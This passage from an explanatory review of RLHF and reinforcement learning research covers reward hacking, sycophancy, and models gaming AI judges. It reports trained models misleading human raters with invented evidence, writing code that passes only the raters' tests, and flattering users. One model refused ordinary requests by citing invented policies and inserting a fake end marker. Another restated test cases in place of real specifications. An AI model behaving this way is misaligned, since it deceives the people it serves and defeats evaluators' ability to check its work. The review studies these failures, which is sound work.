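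More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the improvement in true quality for a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the allowed drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38%. Experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched this slow growth.

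Both sets of experiments use a larger reward model's score as "true" quality, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its raters' judgments, but not how far those judgments depart from the truth. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described both problems in August 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people instead of whether a problem is solved, and said that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the score.

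### An experiment on misled raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF widens the gap between raters' judgments and the correct answers, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, based on the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem (34 on average).

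The models had about 7 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues had already fine-tuned them on sample answers. For reading, they trained one model against a reward model built for the task and another against a general reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

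The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. For each task, these raters judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
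|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

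After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the raters wrote. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and usually failed the raters' first test. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but all of the raters' tests. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

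### The audit

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not be used to check it against the text.

The training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model, too, rarely received enough of it. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and for about 86–88% of examples it answered no. When they reran the original code, the trained models each gave one letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

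Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They showed both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% (the post's appendix gives 36% to 70%). When they kept the newer model but hid the passages again, it learned to do little better than chance. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

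Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because raters in a hurry cannot check a long text either. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model's limits, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. Without that text, the model could not have learned to answer correctly, whatever the reward.

The human results still hold for these particular models. People accepted their wrong answers more often, and the audit did not repeat that part of the study. The audit also weakens the programming result less, because that task's reward did not depend on a missing passage. However, the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task, or the reading task with its task-specific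 reward model.

The reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this study shows how strongly that incentive affects models in normal practice. Their corrected run is evidence that a reward model trained on preferences can improve accuracy when it has the information needed to check an answer. Some of that gain may come from the model making better use of skills it already had, since 49% on a choice between two answers is no better than guessing.

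### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, provides stronger evidence from normal practice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

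The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively. Their approval had gone up even though the quality OpenAI wanted had gone down. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, so the exact contribution of the thumbs-up ratings is unknown.

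Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the prompts.

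They then applied best-of-n to a fine-tuned model that had not been through RLHF. Drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. Reward models favored correction on most of these prompts, and selection made the model more truthful there. After reinforcement learning, the same model was more sycophantic overall than before.

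Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favors correction, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, the result depends on the average of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If P is 55% in nine comparisons out of ten and 1% in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.28, so correction gets the higher reward.

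Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs-up button. They derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they have not tested whether it would make answers worse in other ways.

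### Training against AI judges

Models can also learn to game AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to that of Gao and colleagues. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced the raters and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then used GRPO to train three assistant models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to get high scores from the smaller judges.

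Models trained against the smaller judges that gave a score immediately usually reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but the large judge eventually gave them low scores. Neither bigger judges nor a drift penalty prevented this, though bigger judges delayed it.

Other judges were trained to imitate the large judge's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before judging. Models trained against these judges did well with both their own judge and the large judge, whose scores rose steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues then read the answers of one such model, based on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had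 asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

The same trick worked on another judge. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
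| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

Liu and colleagues had already included warnings about such tricks in the large judge's instructions, and stronger warnings did not help. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also did not show how well it would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning agreed with the large judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the large judge gave much lower final scores to the models trained against the non-reasoning judge.

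The experiment shows that a higher score from a second, independent judge is weak evidence of better answers, because both judges can share a weakness. It doesn't show that training against AI judges produces answers that fool people, since a person would see at once that these refusals are useless.

### Is pleasing people a capability?

Changing people's minds is a measurable skill. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

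Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to the average change in opinion for two open models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's average rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of an August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

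For models that companies had already trained extensively, selection added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The method was best-of-n, which only selects among replies the model can already write. Even so, the selected replies had a larger effect on people, measured directly from their answers to the opinion questions.

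Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The reward model selected replies with more factual claims, adding about one per conversation for the open models. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, writes in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that the drop in accuracy does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that makes more claims may just run out of reliable facts.

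Whether such a gain makes a model more capable depends on the task. A joke or a bedtime story is good mostly because its audience likes it, so approval is a fair measure of quality. Clear explanations and careful attention to instructions also both please raters and help users, as with InstructGPT. But a medical answer or a computer program can win approval and still be wrong, and a model that has become better at defending its wrong answers is more capable only in a way that harms the person asking.

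## The view that training builds new skills

A model that can do every step of a task may still fail the whole task because it rarely combines the steps correctly. On this view, rewarding correct final answers can teach it to combine them, and the resulting procedure is a new skill, much as long multiplication is new to a child who can already add and knows the times tables.

People who hold this view accept that a model learns only from answers it samples, but they think it can learn to solve problems for which it could not previously sample a complete solution. Training can begin with two-part problems, which the model sometimes solves. What it learns may carry over to problems with four or five parts, which it almost never solves at first. The reweighting formula leaves this out because it treats each question separately. An update on one question can help or hurt answers to others, so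 training on easier problems can improve the model's performance on harder problems for which its answers never earned a reward.

### From single functions to combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 simple functions that transform strings of characters. One function drops any character that repeats the one before it, so aab becomes ab. Another puts marks around each character, so ab becomes «a»«b». Applying the first function and then the second to aab gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», so a model has to get the order right as well as each step. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not guess from the names what they did.

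Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, in two stages. In the first, they showed it the code of each function and collected its correct worked answers. They then removed the code from the questions and trained the model to imitate those answers, so it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and they used GRPO to reward it for the correct final string. It received no examples of how to combine functions. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not practiced in the second.

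| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but hardly helped with combinations. Training on pairs also helped with longer chains, raising accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the training had included no chain longer than two.

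Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems did far worse than reinforcement learning, even on new two-function problems. The difference therefore comes from how the training used the scores, not from the choice of problems. The feedback can be very simple. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested new combinations of known commands, such as jumping and turning, and found that two different rewards for the final output worked about equally well.

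The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks and then applied reinforcement learning only to string problems. Training that included pairs of functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, while training on single functions raised it to about 20%. A model that had practiced combining string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The model seems to have learned a general way to work through a chain of steps, which helps only if it knows the individual steps.

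The model that had practiced pairs also made different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors on chains of three functions. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the errors came from ignoring the chain, for instance by analyzing only one function, and over a third came from misreading its structure. The same was true after rejection fine-tuning and after practice on single functions. After practice on pairs, the model never ignored the chain, and its most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

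In the pass@k tests with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of samples grew, as the base models did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On longer chains, the gap widened. For five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one answer to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that such gains don't show up on ordinary benchmarks because base models can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts, which leaves them little to learn.

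A widening gap doesn't prove the starting model lacked the skill altogether. If training raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25, the gap would also widen up to 1,024 samples and close only with far more. Llama's pretraining text very probably included code with functions inside functions, so the model may have had a weak form of the skill from the start.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

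Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection to the string experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They avoided the problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves.

The text follows an invented grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more short strings, and no two rules share a string. Suppose b can expand into dff, c into ae, and a into bc. A contraction reverses an expansion, so dff contracts to b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of expansions and contractions, with only one rule applied at each step.

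In the next stage, the model had to contract a long word to a single letter and write out every step. It earned a reward of 1 if the steps were in the right format, each began where the previous one ended, and the final letter was correct. Otherwise it earned 0. The reward did not depend on whether each step followed the grammar, so the model could also earn it by inventing a shortcut.

An answer could have at most 256 tokens. On level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within that limit. On level 2 it is one step too long, on level 3 two steps too long, and so on. Any solution above level 1 therefore needs a shortcut. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on levels 1 to 5, with 16 problems per level. Before reinforcement learning, the pretrained model solved very few of the harder ones:

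| Answers sampled per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems on levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, even though it had not trained on any problems from those levels. The pretrained model had failed all 16,384 attempts at each level, so its average chance of success there was very probably below 1 in 5,000.

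### How the shortcuts appeared

Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule of the grammar, so they could classify every step the model wrote. With the three example rules, the word dffae takes three single contractions (dffae → bae → bc → a), and a valid shortcut saves one of those steps.

| Kind of rewrite | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Applies rules in sequence (ae → c, then bc → a) |
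| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies separate rules at once (dff → b and ae → c) |
| Spurious | dfa → c | Follows from no combination of rules |

Early in reinforcement learning, successful answers consisted mostly of primitive contractions, which the model learned to carry out more reliably. Macros became more common from about training step 5,000 and outnumbered primitives by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and kept increasing. The model discovered new macros fastest around step 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was mostly reusing shortcuts it had already found.

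Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the model faster at first, then leveled off. Reinforcement learning overtook it and led by the most on the hardest levels. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, most of them spurious, so too little exploration cannot explain why it fell behind.

### What failed answers add

Rejection fine-tuning imitates everything in a correct answer, including a spurious step that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the wrong answers to the same question. Take any feature that an answer may have, such as a particular shortcut. In a group of G answers, of which n are correct, let k⁺ be the number of correct answers with the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues add up the advantages of all the answers with the feature and get

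√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The total is positive if the feature is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, and negative if it is less common.

In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages were +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Suppose one correct answer contains a valid macro that appears in none of the wrong answers, and the other contains a spurious step that also appears in five of the six wrong answers. The advantages of the answers containing the macro add up to +1.73, and those of the answers containing the spurious step add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2. GRPO therefore makes the macro more common and the spurious step less common. Rejection fine-tuning keeps both correct answers and imitates both steps equally.

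The formula ignores the drift penalty and the clipping of updates, so it gives only the direction of the effect. With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would move the model in the same direction as basic reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores, which fits the strong start of rejection fine-tuning. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the later difference to the model repeatedly imitating a limited number of accepted answers, including any accidental steps in them.

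### Logic circuits in a larger model

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model could have memorized the strings that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a general language model about a hundred times larger, had to simplify logic circuits. For example, XOR is true only when its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) reduces to A.

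The researchers replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless symbols and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any examples of the macros they later studied. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers, with responses limited to 128 tokens. On the easiest level, the gate-by-gate solution fits within the limit, and the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits. On the four harder levels, it rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts.

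After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits on each of those four levels within 16 attempts, leaving most circuits on the two hardest levels unsolved. Every solution used at least one valid macro. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked each step with exact logic and found that no solution relied on an invalid macro, so invented shortcuts can't explain the successes.

The model applied some macros far more widely than others:

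| Simplification | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have produced these results from memorized strings. The first three rules all remove a part that is always true or always false, and the model extended this method to a case that training had never required. It never used the fourth rule, which works differently.

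### Are the tasks built to favor composition?

Researchers designed the string, grammar and circuit tasks to favor composition. They taught a model the parts, then rewarded it on problems it could solve only by combining them. In ordinary mathematics, the pretraining data already includes many solutions that combine the parts, so reinforcement learning may add much less skill at combining them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real reasoning are less clearly separated and combine in more varied ways.

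However, rejection fine-tuning started with the same parts, used the same problems, and mostly failed, so the design did not guarantee the result. The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out complete solutions that the base model already gives at a practical rate. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training builds something new.

*Composition-RL* (2026) moves closer to ordinary training by joining existing problems with checkable answers into longer ones. It trained models on problems joined in pairs, then tested them on problems joined in threes. The 4-billion-parameter model got 69% of these right, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are average success rates over eight answers per problem, so they don't show whether the base models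 could have solved the same problems with many more attempts.

### Training for thousands of steps

ProRL, a 2025 project by the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model on a wide range of tasks for an unusually long time to see whether it would gain new abilities. Its developers reported that on some tasks the base model failed no matter how many answers it gave, while the trained model succeeded every time. The base model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

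A second version, ProRL v2, trained for more than 3,000 steps, compared with 450 in the longest run by Yue and colleagues. Its tasks covered mathematics, code, science, following instructions, and logic puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. The developers dropped groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect. They also periodically reset the frozen copy of the model used for the drift penalty, which let the model keep moving away from its starting point. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k.

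But Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, found that this version solved 48 questions that the base model did not, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. The first version had also lost more questions than it gained.

The first version's results varied widely between puzzles. On one hard graph-coloring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. It stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested on three tasks: the pattern puzzle arc_1d, the planning task boxnet, and coloring graphs with 20 points. These results support ProRL's claim, but only on a few kinds of puzzle.

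The gains from longer training also levelled off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the ProRL v2 model for another 535 steps, which raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. When they drew 512 answers per question instead of 16, the score reached 63.0 after 191 steps, and the scores for code and puzzles also rose. Larger groups of answers are more likely to include rare successes. A correct answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 but 40% of groups of 512. Still, these gains are small, and the scores don't show whether the model solved any problem that had previously been out of reach.

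A model can learn to solve new problems without its overall count rising, because it can lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Luck explains part of such a gain, because a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time and may solve it in the next 256. Luck is less likely to explain another of the paper's results, that pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when updates came only from problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that learning from hard problems can enable a model to solve new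 ones while causing it to forget easier ones.

Other runs show no gain. *What Broke & Why* describes a test in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, and it still solved none of the ten it had missed before. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, so it never tried a recipe like ProRL's.

### Writing formal specifications

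The gains were much larger than the losses on a practical programming task. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state what inputs a program may receive and what makes its output correct. For example, a sorting program's output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. The models wrote their specifications in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs.

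The starting model had 27 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on 19,492 examples. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate with one answer per problem from 18.7% to 65.7% on 300 test problems. Wang and colleagues then allowed both models up to 256 answers per problem. Both models solved 256 of the problems, only the trained model solved another 33, only the starting model solved 1, and neither solved the remaining 10. The trained model solved more problems with 8 answers (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256 (85.7%).

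The reward probably helped, because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. A specification scored 0.1 if it did not compile, 0.2 if it compiled but failed a test, 0.4 if it passed the tests but AI judges found it unfaithful or incomplete, and usually 1 if it passed everything. In 37% of the groups of specifications sampled during training, none passed every check, so a right-or-wrong score would have given the model nothing to learn from. With partial credit, the model could learn from 88% of those groups.

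The judges were necessary too. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the training of a 9-billion-parameter model, it learned to restate the given test cases as its specification. The share of such specifications rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. The success rate under the full set of checks fell from 35.8% at step 100 to 20.0% at step 150, while the training reward kept rising.

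The trained 27-billion-parameter model may have become better at satisfying the AI judges, which also took part in the final test, but that cannot explain most of its improvement. Experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed. Verina, a separate benchmark, compares specifications with human-checked references on test cases. With test cases in the prompt, the model's success rate there with one answer rose from 57.3% to 91.9%.

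The starting model would probably solve some of the 33 problems with more attempts, since its success rate was still rising at 256 answers, by 2.7 percentage points for the last doubling. Fine-tuning had also damaged the starting model's other abilities. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen model scored 84.1%, but it scored 31.0% after fine-tuning and 69.3% after further training with reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent new skill may therefore be reasoning ability that the original model had and fine-tuning had suppressed. But the original model solved only 14.3% of the specification problems within four attempts, so if reinforcement learning restored its reasoning, it also combined that reasoning with what fine-tuning had taught the model about writing specifications in Lean.

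## The view that models can outgrow their human teachers

Language models have already done some things that people had tried and failed to do. *Blue from indigo* (Nam, 2026) describes one case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The dispute is about how a model that learns from people can come to outperform them, and how far this can go.

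People who expect models to go far beyond their human teachers give four arguments. Two concern feedback on sampled answers: judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and some scores come from real-world outcomes rather than from a teacher. The other two concern imitation alone: a model can average out the mistakes of many teachers, and predicting what people write can take more skill than writing it. If a model surpasses people through imitation, that is not evidence of what reinforcement learning adds.

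### Judging is often easier than producing

Anyone can check with one multiplication that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that a computer can check the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. A teacher who can't factor a number can therefore still check an answer and reward it only if it is right.

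Factoring also shows that easy checking is not enough. There are more than 10^996 primes with 1,000 digits, so a model that guessed would practically never earn a reward. The argument therefore holds only if the model sometimes succeeds, which is the limit from the support argument, and a judge can recognize success.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do, but not all. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

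Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or tests, can make checking easier. An answer key requires someone to have already solved the problem, so a model trained with one can surpass its teachers only if what it learns carries over to other problems. Good tests, by contrast, can show that a program works even if nobody has written such a program before.

Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, defended the general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his examples is the NeurIPS conference, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet two committees that review the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and reviewers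 can agree on a paper that is wrong.

When a long argument has a hidden flaw, checking it can be harder than writing a new one. One false step out of 200 can make the conclusion worthless, and a reader who has time to check only 20 steps, chosen at random, will miss it 90% of the time. In Leike's programming example, someone who controls only the random numbers used to train a model can plant a backdoor in it. A reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the training code. Leike writes that if a program is too dangerous to run before it is reviewed, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

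The reweighting formula shows how much such a judge can teach. Suppose a share s of a model's arguments are sound, and the judge accepts all of those and a share m of the flawed ones. If training makes the model write only arguments that the judge accepts, and keeps their old proportions, then

share of sound arguments after training = s / (s + (1 − s) × m)

If 10% of a model's arguments are sound and the judge misses 90% of the flawed ones, training raises the share of sound arguments only to 11%. If the judge misses 10%, the share rises to 53%. Real training can do worse, because the model may learn to write in a way that makes errors harder to spot, as in the programming task of Wen and colleagues.

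A judge can also get help from a model that points out flaws. Checking a claim that step 143 is false is much easier than checking all 200 steps, and Leike reports that a model that criticized answers helped people find 50% more flaws, though some may still remain. In other cases, the judge may only need to bring out skills the model already has. Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a poor judge can do this by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

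### Averaging many imperfect teachers

A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024), without using reinforcement learning. They trained small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They limited the games to players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models got no rules, player ratings or view of the board.

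Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, which Zhang and colleagues had set to three strengths. The results depended on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned for that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The third model did not surpass the players in its data, and at a temperature of 1 none of the three did.

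A low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and each has a different blunder that they make the rest of the time. A model that imitates all three gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1 it does no better than the players, but near 0 it always plays the best move. If all three players make the same blunder, however, the model gives that blunder a probability of 60%. At a temperature near 0 it then blunders every time, which is worse than any of the players.

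The method therefore requires varied mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the most variety in games by players rated up to 1,000 and the least in games by players rated up to 1,500. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. This fits the third model's failure. However, the three sets of games also differ in the players' strength, so the comparison can't show that variety is the cause.

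Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some, and most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues write that they found only a reduction in errors, and no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

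In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways a model can outperform every teacher it imitates. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on statements by simulated experts about a made-up world. They first confirmed the effect of averaging. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

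Real experts often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know, so a vote among them may fail. A model can still do better than each expert if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the mixture gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% right, even at a temperature of 1. If each writes half the text on each subject, the model gets 50%.

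A model may also combine facts that no single expert knows in full. One person may know who founded a company, and another may know where the founder was born. A model that learns both facts may be able to name the birthplace of the company's founder. This is closer to a new ability than averaging is. It resembles the combination of skills in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, except that here the model learns from people's text rather than from scores.

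### Predicting can be harder than writing

People often write down things they could not have predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, argue this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Tycho Brahe, a 16th-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws of their motion.

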